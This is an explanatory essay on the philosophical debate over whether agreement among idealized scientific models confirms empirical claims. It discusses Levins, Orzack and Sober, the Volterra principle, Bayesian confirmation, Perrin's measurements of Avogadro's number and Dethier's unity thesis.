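# The objection that robustness across models cannot confirm empirical claims

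## Models, idealizations and the claim that agreement counts as evidence

Robustness analysis is the practice of deriving one result from several different scientific models to find out how far to trust it. Ecologists, economists and climate scientists often use it because they study systems that nobody can describe completely. Suppose five ecologists each model the same fishery with equations. Each model contains assumptions that its author knows to be false, and these differ from model to model. All five models imply that heavier fishing will leave fewer predatory fish and more of their prey. Is that agreement a reason to believe that this will happen in the sea?

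In *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology* (1966), the population biologist Richard Levins argued that agreement among models can be evidence for a claim about the world. The biologist Steven Orzack and the philosopher Elliott Sober objected in 1993 that such agreement shows nothing about the world unless scientists already know that at least one of the models is true. Philosophers of science still debate the question.

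### What follows from a false model

In this debate, a model is a set of assumptions, usually written as equations or a computer program, that scientists study in place of some part of the world. That part of the world is the model's target system, which might be the fish of the northern Adriatic or a city's housing market. An idealization is an assumption that the modellers know to be false of the target system. For example, a physicist who treats an ice rink as frictionless is idealizing, since real ice has a little friction.

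Philosophers distinguish distortions like this one from omissions, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Models in Science* explains. An astronomer who describes the planets as perfect spheres has said something false, which isn't true of one who describes only their positions and leaves out nearly everything else about them. In practice the line is blurry, because omitting a factor that affects the outcome can do as much harm as misdescribing it.

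A result follows from a model when it must be true if all the model's assumptions are true. Modellers can sometimes show this with algebra. When the equations are too hard, they run them on a computer and learn what happens in the cases tried. Either way, the link between assumptions and result holds whether or not the assumptions are true. For example, "all fish are mammals" and "whales are fish" together imply that whales are mammals, which is true. Replacing whales with trout leaves the reasoning valid but makes the conclusion false. So a valid derivation from an idealized model does not show whether the result is true of the target system.

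### Predators, prey and a poison

The standard example in this literature began with a puzzle about fish markets. Umberto D'Ancona, who was studying the market statistics of Trieste, Venice and Fiume, noticed that the proportions of the various species had shifted during the First World War, when fishing in the Adriatic fell off. The voracious selachians, the group that includes sharks and rays, had gained. D'Ancona asked the mathematician Vito Volterra whether there might be a mathematical reason. Volterra (1928), in *Variations and Fluctuations of the Number of Individuals in Animal Species*, answered with a pair of equations. Alfred Lotka had reached the same pair separately, and they now carry both names. With x for the number of prey and y for the number of predators, they are:

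dx/dt = ax − bxy

dy/dt = −cy + dxy

Without predators, the prey multiply at rate a. Predators kill prey at rate bxy, which is proportional to how often the two species meet. Predators die off at rate c when they have no prey, and eating prey adds new predators at rate dxy.

With a = 1, b = 0.1, c = 0.5 and d = 0.02, the prey hold steady when a = by, which means 10 predators, and the predators hold steady when c = dx, which means 25 prey. If the populations start anywhere else, with some of each, they cycle around this point endlessly. Volterra proved that the point gives the average of each population over a cycle. Dividing the first equation by x shows that the logarithm of the prey population changes at the rate a − by. Over one full cycle the prey return to their starting number, so the total change in the logarithm is zero, and the average of y has to be a/b. The same argument applied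 to the second equation gives c/d for the average of x.

Adding a poison that kills both species at a rate of 0.2 lowers prey growth from 1 to 0.8 and raises predator mortality from 0.5 to 0.7. The new equilibrium has 0.7/0.02 = 35 prey and 0.8/0.1 = 8 predators, so there are more prey than before, even though the poison kills them. This happens because the equilibrium number of prey depends only on c and d, the two constants in the predators' equation. It is the number of prey needed to keep the predator population steady, and predators that die faster need more food to replace their losses.

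The general result, called the Volterra principle, is that anything that kills predators and prey in proportion to their numbers will raise the average number of prey and lower the average number of predators. Volterra stated that this holds only while the killing rate is below the prey's own growth rate, here 1. Above that rate, both species die out. Fishing kills predators and prey in this way, so a wartime pause in fishing should favour the predators, as D'Ancona had found.

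The equations are badly false as a description of fish. Volterra acknowledged several of the idealizations. The model treats the number of animals as varying continuously, so it allows fractions of a fish. It also assumes that births happen at every moment instead of in hatching seasons, and that all members of a species are identical in age and size. Levins added that the equations leave out time lags and any effect of a species' own density on its growth, so prey without predators would increase forever. The model also assumes that the prey have nowhere to hide.

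Some consequences of the equations clearly result from these simplifications. Räz (2017), in *The Volterra Principle Generalized*, points out that small extra terms in the equations can qualitatively change the model's behaviour. For example, the endless cycle vanishes when a modeller puts even a slight limit on the growth of the prey. The match with the fish markets is some ordinary observational evidence for the Volterra principle. But Räz treats Volterra's account as showing only how the shift could possibly have come about, since it establishes the pattern in just one very simple model. Levins wanted a method for answering questions such as whether the principle, like the endless cycle, disappears when the simplifications change.

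### Levins's proposal

Levins thought it was hopeless to build a faithful model of interacting, evolving populations. Such a model might need 100 simultaneous partial differential equations with time lags and hundreds of parameters, many of which would take a lifetime each to measure. The computers of 1966 could not have solved the equations, and even a solution would have been a mass of symbols with no meaning for a biologist. Modellers therefore had to simplify, and he thought they could not have as much generality, realism and precision as they wanted all at once. He and the ecologist Robert MacArthur preferred to give up precision, asking whether a quantity would go up or down but not by how much. In the poison example, the most one could hope to carry over to a real lake is the direction of the change, not the count of 35 prey.

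When a simplified model produces a result, it is often hard to tell whether the result comes from the essentials of the model or from the details of the simplifications. Levins compared the case with a map. Everybody who reads a map knows that distances on the paper correspond to distances on the ground, that the colours are arbitrary, and that a microscope would reveal only paper fibres. With a mathematical model of a population, it is not always obvious when one is studying the equivalent of the fibres. Physicists can often use a well-tested general theory to work out how much error each idealization introduces, as Weisberg (2005) observes in *Robustness Analysis*, but population biology has no such theory.

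Levins proposed treating the same problem with several models that make different simplifications but share a biological assumption. If the models all lead to similar results, he called the shared result a robust theorem, meaning that it is relatively free of the details of any single model. He concluded that "our truth is the intersection of independent lies."

Lehtinen's *Inferential rules for confirmatory robustness* applies philosophers' now fairly settled vocabulary to the predator-prey case. The core, C, consists of the assumptions that all the models share, here that more predators slow the growth of the prey and more prey speed the growth of the predators. Any other assumption needed to derive the result is an auxiliary assumption, A. Many auxiliaries, such as the assumption that prey cannot take cover, are false, and modellers often adopt them just to keep the mathematics manageable.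 The result, R, is that a general poison increases the prey and decreases the predators. A result is derivationally robust when it follows from several models that have the same core and different auxiliaries.

Levins's own example was the claim that species in an uncertain environment will evolve broad niches, meaning that they will come to live under a wide range of conditions. He derived it from three models. The first has distinct environments that can be more or less alike. In the second, the environments form a continuum, and being well fitted to one does not help in any other. Both models calculate the best possible population and ignore genetics, so a sceptic could suspect that they agree because of these shared assumptions. Levins therefore built a third model with a simple genetic system, one gene in two variants, and again found that uncertainty could favour a broader niche.

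Levins also gave an example of agreement between models that he did not trust. In the logistic equation, dx/dt = rx(K − x)/K, growth slows as the population nears a ceiling K set by the environment. The equation implies that populations with a high intrinsic growth rate, r, will be smaller on average. The biologist Egbert Leigh had shown that the same result holds in a quite different model, a Volterra system with many species and no such ceiling. Levins nevertheless called the theorem fragile and refused to assert it as biological fact. In both models a high r speeds up the growth of a small population, but it also speeds up the crash of an overlarge one. Nobody had intended r to have the second effect, and it may not have that effect in real animals.

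Levins also noted that the result can reverse if the modeller adds a term −px for outside predators. With that term the population settles at K(1 − p/r), so for K = 100 and p = 0.2 it settles at 60 when r is 0.5 and at 80 when r is 1. The faster-growing population is now the larger one. Even for Levins, then, a count of agreeing models was not enough, because it also mattered what else the models had in common.

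### From the models to the world

When models agree, one might conclude that R follows from C and does not depend essentially on the auxiliaries, or that R is true of the target system. The slogan about lies conflates these two conclusions.

Levins (1993), in *A Response to Orzack and Sober*, set out the reasoning for the first of these. Suppose that C together with A₁ implies R, that C together with A₂ implies R, and so on. Then C together with "A₁ or A₂ or any of the others" implies R. If the list covers every admissible possibility, one of its members must hold, and it follows by elementary logic that C implies R by itself. Real lists are never complete, so for them Levins made the weaker claim that the wider the range of auxiliaries, the more confident one can be that C usually implies R. That confidence rests on a judgement, which logic cannot supply, about how well the models tried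 so far represent the untried ones.

The second conclusion also requires C to be true of the target system. Levins accepted this. He denied that he was offering a way to reach the truth without observation, and said that scientists use observation both to choose the core and to test the predictions. But his 1966 paper is easy to read as making a stronger claim. Houkes, Šešelja and Vaesen (2023), in *Robustness analysis*, describe a strong reading on which a result's robustness is itself evidence that the result is true, whatever anyone has observed. Such evidence would be very valuable in fields where direct tests are hard to obtain. They report wide agreement, however, that robustness cannot provide it, or can do so only under conditions too strict to explain why so many modellers rely on robustness.

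Whether it can do something less depends on what "evidence" means. Most of the participants use the language of probability. Evidence E confirms a hypothesis H when it raises the probability of H, and Bayes' theorem gives the size of the rise:

P(H | E) = P(H) × P(E | H) / P(E)

Here P(H | E) is the probability of H given E. It is higher than the initial probability of H exactly when E is more likely given H than overall. If the initial probability of H is 0.1 and E is twice as likely given H as overall, P(H | E) is 0.2.

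Evidence incrementally confirms a hypothesis if it raises the hypothesis's probability, however slightly. Absolute confirmation requires a probability high enough to rely on, and 0.2 is far too low. Evidence that lowers a hypothesis's probability from 0.95 to 0.9 counts against it but still leaves it very probable. Maher (2005) shows that the two kinds of confirmation obey different rules. Seeing one black raven cannot in general make it probable that all ravens are black, though it may well raise the probability. Evidence also cannot make two incompatible hypotheses both highly probable, but it can raise the probability of both. Agreement among models can do this. We would expect the five models to agree if the core produces the result, and also if a simplification common to all five produces it. Agreement can therefore raise the probability of both hypotheses, while lowering the probability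 that the models have nothing relevant in common.

Bayes' theorem also implies that agreement cannot make the five fishery models any more likely to be true if the modeller is certain they are false. Each model then has a probability of zero, which stays zero whatever it is multiplied by. If agreement raises the probability of anything, it must be the probability of the result R, or of the conditional claim that R holds where C does.

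Much of the later dispute depends on whether robustness is supposed to provide incremental confirmation, which raises a claim's probability, or absolute confirmation, which conventionally requires a probability above one half. Lehtinen concedes that many of the published criticisms would be apt if robustness were supposed to provide absolute confirmation, and defends only the incremental kind. Showing that five false models can agree on a falsehood does not refute this defense, because their agreement might still raise the claim's probability. However, the raised probability may still be too low to act on, so proving an increase does not by itself give a fishery manager a reason to base next year's catch on the models.

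## Orzack and Sober's argument that agreement is redundant or uninformative

Orzack and Sober met in the early 1980s, during Sober's sabbatical in the laboratory of the evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin, and began discussing Levins's 1966 paper. Sober (2022), in *Philosophy in Science*, recalls that they could not see how deducing a result from several false models could be evidence that the result is true. They also thought Levins had never clearly defined generality, realism and precision, the qualities he said modellers could not maximize at the same time.

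Orzack and Sober (1993) set out both criticisms in *A Critical Assessment of Levins's The Strategy of Model Building*, and *The Quarterly Review of Biology* published Levins's reply in the same issue. Orzack and Sober wrote that robustness "lacks proper definition" and that its bearing on truth is "highly problematic" (quoted in Bycroft 2010, *Going Outside the Model*). Their argument depends on what scientists already know about the models when they notice that the models agree.

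### What scientists know about the models

Suppose modelers know that one of their models is true, but not which one. A doctor may be in this position if she knows that a patient has one of two infections and that the same antibiotic cures both. She can prescribe it without finding out which infection the patient has. Thoma (2012), in *On the Robustness of Economic Models*, states the inference with two premises: one of the models is true, and all of them yield the result R. It follows that R is true.

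Orzack and Sober accepted this inference, but the doctor can rely on it only because earlier tests ruled out every other illness. The agreement between her two diagnoses did not help rule them out. If she also knows which infection the patient has, the other diagnosis is redundant. Agreement is of some use when she doesn't know, because she would need another test if the two infections called for different drugs.

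Now suppose scientists know that every model is false. For example, the theory that whales are sharks and the theory that they are trout are both false. Both imply that whales have backbones, which is true, and that they have gills, which is false. Because the theories agree on both results, their agreement alone can't show which result is true, and adding a theory that whales are herring wouldn't help.

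Scientists often don't know whether any of their models is true. Orzack and Sober held that agreement among models does not help in this case either. Deriving R from one more model tells a scientist what that model implies but not whether it is true, so she seems no better able to judge whether R is true.

One can read this argument as being about proof or about evidence. Levins summarized it as a point about proof: false models that all imply R do not make R true, and models whose truth is unknown do not prove it. That point is correct but not very damaging, because hardly anybody thinks that agreement among idealized models proves anything. Sober later made clear that the puzzle was about evidence, which leaves Levins the harder question of why agreement should raise the probability of R at all.

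### The argument in numbers

Suppose that three models contradict one another, so that at most one of them can be true. A scientist gives them probabilities of 0.20, 0.15 and 0.10, and all three imply R. The probability that one of the three is true is then 0.45, and in that event R is certain. The remaining 0.55 is the probability that none of them is true. If r is the probability of R in that event, then:

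P(R) = 0.45 + 0.55r

If r is 0.5, the probability of R is 0.725. If r is zero, the probability of R is 0.45, its minimum. The scientist gets this minimum from the probabilities she had already given the models, presumably because of past observations or a background theory she trusts. Without those probabilities, knowing that all three models imply R would not give her a minimum.

If she knew that one of the three was true, their probabilities would add up to 1. The term with r would vanish and R would be certain, as it was for the doctor. If all three models are idealized and she takes them literally, each has a probability of zero, and the equation becomes:

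P(R) = r

But r is the probability of R if all three models are false, and she is already sure that they are. So the equation reduces to the trivial claim that the probability of R equals itself. It would still do so if she added 300 more idealized models that imply R.

Most of the models in this debate are idealized, so it is hard to defend giving one of them a probability such as 0.20 of being literally true. A scientist who compares them is therefore usually left with P(R) = r.

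This leaves open the possibility that knowing that the false models agree should raise r. But the reason can't be that one of the models might be true, so anyone who wants to defend robustness for idealized models has to find a different reason.

### Shared assumptions and independence

Orzack and Sober's rival explanation of the agreement is that the models may all yield R because they share a feature that may not exist in the world. The shark and trout theories agree about gills because both treat whales as fish. Levins's own fragile theorem, that fast-growing populations are smaller on average, is a biological example of this problem.

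Levins called the models "independent lies", and Orzack and Sober asked what "independent" could mean. Two statements are logically independent if the truth or falsity of one doesn't determine whether the other is true. Competing models of the same system usually aren't independent in this sense, because if one is true the others must be false. They aren't probabilistically independent either. If two models with probabilities of 0.20 and 0.15 were independent, the probability that both are true would be 0.20 × 0.15, or 0.03, but for models that contradict each other it is zero.

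In everyday usage, people might call two models independent if they have little in common, but Levins wanted his models to share a biological core. Perhaps he meant that the models' false assumptions are unrelated and so unlikely to bias the result in the same direction. He would then need a way to tell when false assumptions are unrelated, which his 1966 paper did not supply. Bycroft thinks this problem of independence was Orzack and Sober's real criticism, and that their critics mostly answered a different criticism.

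Orzack and Sober also worried that robustness looks like a non-empirical form of confirmation. A theorist can show that five models of a fish population imply a result R without anyone observing a fish. If that counts as evidence about fish, she seems to have learned about them by studying only her own equations.

People can learn about the world by calculating, so the charge needs some care. A shopkeeper who adds up the day's receipts finds out how much money should be in the till, without any new receipts. She can trust her total only if the receipts are accurate, because careful addition won't correct them. Likewise, deriving R can show what follows from observations that scientists have already made. To answer the charge, a defender of robustness has to say which observations support the assumptions behind R.

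### Woodward's completeness condition

The philosopher James Woodward reached a similar conclusion about the analysis of economic data. In *Some varieties of robustness* (2006), he distinguishes several things that researchers call robustness and warns that an argument for valuing one of them may not apply to another. One variety is inferential robustness. An economist needs further assumptions to infer a conclusion, S, from a fixed set of data, D, and she has several competing sets of assumptions with no strong reason to prefer any of them. S is inferentially robust if D supports it whichever set she uses.

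Applied economists generally regard this as a reason to believe S. Most find it obvious and typically offer no argument for it, as the economist Kevin Hoover remarked in a passage that Thoma quotes.

Houkes and Vaesen report in *Robust!* that Woodward's condition for this inference is completeness, meaning that agreement warrants belief in S if and only if the list of assumptions covers all the possibilities. Some lists meet this condition. Suppose that 1,000 people receive a survey, of whom 520 answer yes, 460 answer no and 20 don't reply. The analyst doesn't know what the missing 20 think, but between 0 and 20 of them would have said yes. The total for yes is therefore between 520 and 540, so she can safely report a majority.

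For most economic questions, it is harder to list every possible model. An analyst who wants to know how much a year of schooling adds to wages has to assume some mathematical relationship between the two. She might try a straight line, a logarithm and a quadratic curve, and get much the same answer from each. But there are infinitely many other curves, and wages may also depend on something nobody recorded. Adding models brings the list closer to complete, but also makes it more likely that some model will fail to yield S. Houkes and Vaesen call this the robustness-completeness trade-off.

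Woodward could not see how to relax the condition without losing the warrant for belief. He concluded that inferential robustness does not confirm anything, and that it is scientifically useful mainly for revealing hidden assumptions that otherwise different models share, so that researchers might test some of those assumptions.

That seems slightly too strict. In the example with three models, the list was far from complete and still guaranteed R a probability of 0.45. A list with a 90 percent chance of containing the truth would guarantee 0.9, and Thoma also suggests that a high degree of confidence might be enough. So support for a conclusion can decline gradually as the list becomes less complete. However, a long list isn't necessarily nearly complete. Fifty models that all treat the number of fish as continuous are no more likely to include the literal truth than five such models.

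Woodward treated agreement among theoretical models separately, calling it derivational robustness. In such cases the researcher has usually already observed the result and wants to know how much its derivation depends on the details of the model. But Thoma argues that philosophers who treat this kind of agreement as confirmation end up relying on either completeness or the independence of the models. If she is right, Woodward's condition also applies to many defences of Levins.

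Houkes and Vaesen reply that a modeller can't avoid the problem by considering only a family of models she already finds credible, because the family's credibility then comes from whatever made her choose it. They imagine a study of weights joined by springs and sliding on a frictionless surface. By trying springs of different stiffness, a physicist may learn which behaviour all these models share, and perhaps which part of their structure produces it. But since every model leaves out friction, their agreement can't show that leaving it out was reasonable. If the modeller drops the restriction and considers models of every sort, she needs the complete list again.

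### Levins's reply

Levins thought the division into known truth, known falsehood and ignorance was irrelevant to his problem. He complained that formal analysis counts a model as false if it is partly true and partly false, as most models scientists work with are. A model may also be much better for one purpose than for another. The equation dN/dt = rN, in which a population grows at a constant rate forever, is very unrealistic as a general account of populations. But bacteriologists use it to tell species apart while a culture is growing exponentially, when the equation applies by definition.

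For Levins, the modeller needs to find out what follows from the true part of a model. The whale theories show how several false models can help. The shark and trout theories share a true claim, that whales are vertebrates, and a false one, that whales are fish. Suppose that a zoologist adds the theory that whales are lizards. It also implies that whales have backbones, but not that they have gills. She has now learned that the result about gills depends on treating whales as fish and that the result about backbones does not. She learned this by comparing three false theories, which is a good answer to the question of what anyone could gain by studying models that are all false.

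It is only part of what she needs, because she also has to know that whales are vertebrates. Levins agreed that this knowledge has to come from observation. So the charge that he wanted to confirm results without observation mostly fails, at least against his 1993 position.

The reply is weaker against the worry about shared assumptions. If the zoologist had never thought of lizards, the gills would have seemed just as robust as the backbones. Levins's logic shows that R follows from everything the models share, which may include a falsehood as well as the core. A false assumption that stays in every model is an undischarged idealization, and varying the other assumptions will not test it. Levins could answer that modellers should vary that assumption too, but they can do so only if someone has noticed it.

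Levins's proof that the core implies R by itself also has a difficulty. It requires the variable parts of the models to cover every admissible alternative. If they do, and the core is true, then one of the models must be true. This is the doctor's situation, in which Orzack and Sober had already granted that R follows. Levins's argument therefore validly establishes R only if we know that one of the models is true, which is the knowledge Orzack and Sober had said the inference depends on.

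For incomplete lists, Levins made only the weaker claim that the core usually implies R. He thought this unexciting as mathematics but said it "may be good biology". This part of his reply matters most for idealized models, and one can quantify it.

Suppose a biologist gives the core a probability of 0.8. She gives R a probability of 0.5 if the core is true and 0.3 if it is false, so the probability of R is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.3, or 0.46. She then derives R from many models with the same core, which persuades her to raise the 0.5 to 0.7. The probability of R rises to 0.62. All of her models may still be literally false, so the zeros in the earlier calculation do not prevent the increase. If she had given the core a probability of only 0.1, the same derivations would have raised the probability of R from 0.32 to 0.34.

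Levins could therefore explain how r might rise, but his logic does not justify the step from 0.5 to 0.7. The biologist has learned that R follows from the core combined with various false assumptions, and she infers that R probably also holds in the real conditions, which she has not tried. That inference may be reasonable if the real conditions resemble those in her models or fall between them, but Orzack and Sober could still ask how she knows that they do.

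Levins also did not say what makes models independent. In his reply he asked instead that the variable parts differ as widely as possible and span the range of plausible assumptions. Thoma distinguishes two ways of arguing from agreement. A modeller who argues that the list of models probably contains the right assumptions needs the list to be extensive, and it doesn't matter whether the models have errors in common. Independence becomes important when she argues that the agreement would otherwise be too great a coincidence. Levins shifts in his reply from independence toward coverage, which may be why Bycroft thinks he missed the point.

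Levins's reply also addresses what R is supposed to mean. He noted that scientists can use a theoretical result to predict what one particular system will do, to claim what happens if nothing else interferes, or to identify the direction in which a process pushes without predicting the outcome. The Volterra principle might be right about the direction in which poison pushes a lake's prey population even if a disease wipes out the prey that year. Agreement among models could more plausibly support the claim about direction than a forecast for the lake. Levins described the search for robust theorems as a way of finding out "how much we can get away with not knowing" while still understanding a system.

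Levins ended by denying that a formal framework was the right way to evaluate a research strategy. This is the least convincing part of his reply, since his own best answer to Orzack and Sober is a short piece of formal logic.

### Premises open to attack

One premise of the argument is that only the truth of the models matters. But a model that is false as a whole might still be adequate for a particular question, such as whether prey will increase or decrease. If adequacy replaces truth, idealized models no longer automatically receive a probability of zero. However, if every model implies R, the claim that at least one of them is right about R is equivalent to the claim that R is true. A scientist who relies on that claim therefore needs a separate reason to trust the models, such as their past success with similar questions.

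Agreement can raise the probability of R even when scientists don't know whether any of the models is true, if they didn't know in advance what the models imply. Suppose the scientist with the three models has not yet worked out what the least probable one implies, and thinks R has an even chance if that model is true. The model, which has a probability of 0.10, then contributes 0.10 × 0.5, or 0.05, to the probability of R. When she finds that the model implies R, its contribution rises to 0.10. This kind of increase can never exceed the probability of the model itself, so an idealized model with a probability of zero still contributes nothing.

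The argument also assumes that evidence has to bear on R directly. Lehtinen accepts Orzack and Sober's conclusion if only direct evidence counts, but points out that real models usually have many results, and evidence for some of these may support R indirectly. If the models that imply the Volterra principle also imply something ecologists have observed, and both results depend on the same core, then the observation may support the principle before anyone has tested it directly by adding poison to a lake.

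## Agreement among measurements compared with agreement among models

Hardly anyone extends Orzack and Sober's doubts about models to measurements. When several different instruments give the same value for a quantity, scientists take this as strong evidence that the value is right. Defenders of Levins would like to treat agreement among models in the same way. Whether they can do so depends on why agreement among measurements is so convincing.

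### Perrin's thirteen methods

At the start of the twentieth century, some scientists still doubted that molecules existed. The French physicist Jean Perrin set out to determine Avogadro's number, N, then defined as the number of molecules in 32 grams of oxygen. Thoma recounts that Perrin could draw on thirteen different methods.

One method used tiny grains of resin in water. Gravity pulls the grains down, but collisions with water molecules stop them from all settling at the bottom, so they thin out with height, as air does above the ground. How fast they thin out depends on the weight of a grain and on N. Perrin counted the grains at different heights under a microscope and calculated that N was about 6.8 × 10²³.

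Another method used radium, which gives off alpha particles that turn into helium atoms. A gram of radium and its decay products give off about 4.3 × 10¹⁸ of these particles in a year, and the helium they form fills about 0.16 cubic centimetres. N atoms of helium fill about 22,400 cubic centimetres, so N is 4.3 × 10¹⁸ × 22,400 / 0.16, or about 6.0 × 10²³. Perrin's own figure for this method was 6.4 × 10²³. He got 6.2 × 10²³ from the viscosity of gases and 6.4 × 10²³ from the light that hot bodies emit. The thirteen values in his book *Atoms* (1913) run from about 6.0 to 7.5 × 10²³, and the modern value is 6.02 × 10²³.

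The agreement is rough, but if molecules did not exist, the methods' results could easily have differed by a factor of a million. A mistake about the size of the resin grains would not affect a count of alpha particles. Kuorikoski, Lehtinen and Marchionni (2010), in *Economic Modelling as Robustness Analysis*, call this the most celebrated argument from coincidence in the philosophy of science.

In *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination* (1981), the philosopher William Wimsatt built a general account around cases like this one. He describes robustness analysis as a four-step procedure. Researchers apply several independent methods, look for what stays the same across them, find out how far that sameness extends and what it depends on, and explain any cases where it fails.

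Wimsatt supports the procedure with arithmetic. If each of m methods fails independently with probability p, the probability that they all fail is pᵐ. With p = 0.1 and three methods, that is 0.001. A single argument with m steps, each of which must succeed, works with probability (1 − p)ᵐ, which for ten steps is 0.35. So a fallible researcher does better with several short arguments than with one long one. Perrin's case is stronger than the arithmetic suggests, because thirteen faulty methods would also have had to give roughly the same wrong number.

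This assumes that the failures are unrelated. Three chemists who use the same faulty balance will agree and be wrong. Wimsatt calls such agreement illusory robustness and thinks it explains a broad class of mistaken inferences in science.

Wimsatt's list of methods includes deriving a result from different models, so for him Levins's models and Perrin's experiments belong together.

### Three kinds of agreement

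Woodward would distinguish agreement among measurements from agreement among models. He uses the term "measurement robustness" for cases in which different ways of measuring a quantity give the same value, and Perrin's work is the standard example.

Thoma's example of inferential robustness, where the data stay fixed and only the assumptions vary, is a study of changes in North American hydrology. The climate researchers had to make uncertain assumptions about natural variability and about the pattern that human influence leaves in the climate, and they reported that their result held under several alternative assumptions.

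The economist Abhijit Banerjee gave an example of derivational robustness. He built a model in which people choose one after another and can see what earlier people chose. After the first few choices, everyone copies the crowd, even if the crowd is wrong. Banerjee suggested that much the same happens if people know how many others chose each option but not in what order, or if they can pay to wait. He formally worked out only one of his six variations on the model.

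The three cases differ in how much new data they involve. Each of Perrin's methods produced new data, the climate researchers reused the data they had, and Banerjee needed none to vary his assumptions. Woodward also has a fourth category, causal robustness, for a relationship in the world that persists when conditions change. For example, a country's economy might follow the same seasonal pattern in booms and recessions, whether or not anyone had ever modelled it.

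### Why models might be different

A measurement result depends causally on the target system. If radium gave off twice as many alpha particles, a working counter would register twice as many. An ecologist's derivation of the Volterra principle does not depend on the fish in the Adriatic in this way, because the algebra would come out the same even if they had all died.

Unlike an experimental result, a result derived from a model is not itself empirical evidence, so deriving it again from a second model doesn't add an observation. Lehtinen applies the same basic rules of inference to agreement among measurements and agreement among models, but thinks this difference is large enough that the two need separate accounts.

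In *Robustness and Reality*, Eronen thinks we have good reason to believe that something is real if scientists can detect, measure or produce it in several independent ways, as they can with electrons. In his view, Orzack and Sober's complaint about non-empirical confirmation does not apply to this kind of robustness, because it typically involves observation. He thinks the complaint does apply to derivational robustness, and he doubts that models with the same core count as independent ways of finding anything out.

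Another difference is that all thirteen of Perrin's methods could be sound at once, whereas models with incompatible assumptions cannot all be true. The philosopher Nancy Cartwright made this point in *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness* (1991) against econometricians, who often fit several equations to the same data and trust a result that appears in all of them. She argued that such equations are "different ways of doing the same thing", unlike separate instruments. Wages cannot rise with schooling along both a straight line and a logarithmic curve, so an economist who tries both equations knows that at least one is wrong.

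Cartwright considered the econometricians' inference a crude induction. They reasoned that because the result held in every equation they tried, it would hold in the true one. Induction can be reasonable, as when someone draws fifty white balls at random from an urn and expects the next one to be white. But economists choose equations that are familiar or easy to estimate rather than drawing them at random, and the true equation may have neither feature.

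Derivations do not always compete in this way. Wimsatt cites Richard Feynman's observation that physicists can derive the same fundamental laws from several different starting points. Those starting points are compatible, so if an experiment overturns one, the others still support the law. The straight line and the logarithmic curve can't jointly support a result in this way, because accepting one means rejecting the other.

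### Dethier's case for unity

In *The Unity of Robustness*, Dethier (2022) argues that agreement among models confirms a hypothesis under the same conditions as agreement among experiments. He calls this thesis unity. He knew of only two other philosophers who had explicitly endorsed it, one of them Schupbach.

His argument has two premises. The first is that a model's output can be evidence about the world. Suppose a student wants to know whether an object that has fallen for one second is moving at about 10 metres per second. She can drop something and measure its speed with a radar gun, or she can calculate the speed from a model of free fall. Either method gives her a reason to believe the answer, provided the gun or the model is good.

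The other premise is that the rules of probability combine pieces of evidence in the same way whatever their source. For a hypothesis H and two pieces of evidence, E₁ and E₂:

P(E₁ & E₂ | H) / P(E₁ & E₂ | not-H) = V × [P(E₁ | H) / P(E₁ | not-H)] × [P(E₂ | H) / P(E₂ | not-H)]

The left side measures how strongly the two pieces of evidence together favour H, and the two bracketed fractions measure how strongly each favours it alone. V measures how varied the evidence is. It is high if E₁ and E₂ tend to occur together when H is true but not when H is false.

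Suppose that two models each have a probability of 0.8 of supporting H if H is true and 0.2 if it is false. If both support H and their errors are unrelated, V is 1 and the two outputs together favour H by 4 × 4, or 16 to 1. This raises the probability of H from 0.5 to 0.94. But if the second model is a disguised copy of the first, it will always give the same output, so the pair favours H by only 4 to 1, the same as the first model alone. V is then 1/4, and the probability of H rises only to 0.8. With the same probabilities, two radar guns with unrelated faults would also favour H by 16 to 1, and one gun whose display two people read would favour it by 4 to 1.

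Dethier then considers several reasons why models might need special treatment. One is that models are not empirical. He replies that scientists rely on models even when they measure things. A physicist trusts a pendulum more when it swings through a small angle because a model of the pendulum implies that small swings give more accurate results. Dethier is willing to grant that a model merely encodes what scientists already knew. Scientists can still learn from working out its consequences, as the shopkeeper does when she adds up her receipts, and so become more confident in H.

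He answers Cartwright by distinguishing a model's assumptions from its output. Newtonian models of the solar system rest on assumptions that physicists know to be false, yet they give very accurate positions for most of the planets. Models based on Einstein's theory contradict the Newtonian ones but give nearly the same positions. So incompatible models can both be accurate, and accuracy is what matters in deciding whether to believe their output.

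This deals with the point about incompatibility, but I don't think it disposes of the charge of crude induction.

 

Astronomers trust Newtonian models because they have checked thousands of the models' predictions. An econometrician seldom has such a record for her equations, and without one, she can't tell whether her models are accurate just from the fact that some false models are.

Another objection is that a new experiment adds data and a new model does not. Dethier distinguishes two benefits of a second experiment, more data and a different instrument. If a bathroom scale consistently reads two kilograms too high, weighing yourself a thousand times averages out the random variation but not the two-kilogram error, which you could detect only with a different scale. The benefit of extra data therefore shrinks towards zero as the data accumulate, while the benefit of changing the instrument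 remains. Dethier identifies robustness with this second benefit, which a different model can also provide.

The philosophers Jay Odenbaugh and Anna Alexandrova object that the models in a family always share some idealizations, which may explain why they agree. Dethier accepts that this can keep the probability of H too low for anyone to claim knowledge. But agreement may still raise that probability, and experiments that all rely on one questionable instrument have the same weakness. He complains that philosophers tend to compare families of nearly identical models with Perrin's experiments, when it would be fairer to compare such families with a few thermometers of the same make.

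Dethier is right about the formula, but it doesn't explain why a model's output should be more probable if H is true. For a radar gun, the reason is that the object's speed affects the reading. The model of free fall gives 9.8 metres per second because physicists measured the strength of gravity and put the value into the model. If gravity had been twice as strong, they would have built a model with a different output. So the world influences the model, but through earlier observations. A second instrument usually responds to the target separately, whereas a second model may rely on the same observations as the first. And some assumptions aren't based on observations of the target, as when a modeller makes the equations easier by assuming that prey cannot hide.

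Dethier himself expects agreement among models to be weaker evidence than agreement among measurements in most cases. As scientists learn more about a system, they find more ways to measure it. Perrin, for example, could use his grains only because theory already connected their behaviour with the energy of molecules. But the more scientists know, the more facts a new model has to fit, so it becomes harder to build one that is both acceptable and really different. Modellers therefore tend to compare many models of the systems they understand least, where each model is weak evidence on its own.

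### A simulation tuned to data

Many models fall between an instrument and a pure derivation, because modellers tune them, adjusting the constants until the output matches observations. Suppose two teams simulate a fishery with different equations and tune their simulations to the same twenty years of catch records. Both simulations reproduce the records and predict that the stock will collapse if fishing doubles.

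The simulations' match with the past twenty years of catch records adds little, since both teams adjusted their constants to get it. Their shared prediction is more interesting because neither team aimed for it. The fish affected the catch records, the records determined the constants, and the constants affect the prediction. This is a problem for the view that a model's output never depends on the target system. But the second simulation used no new data, so the agreement is closer to Woodward's inferential robustness than to the agreement among Perrin's measurements.

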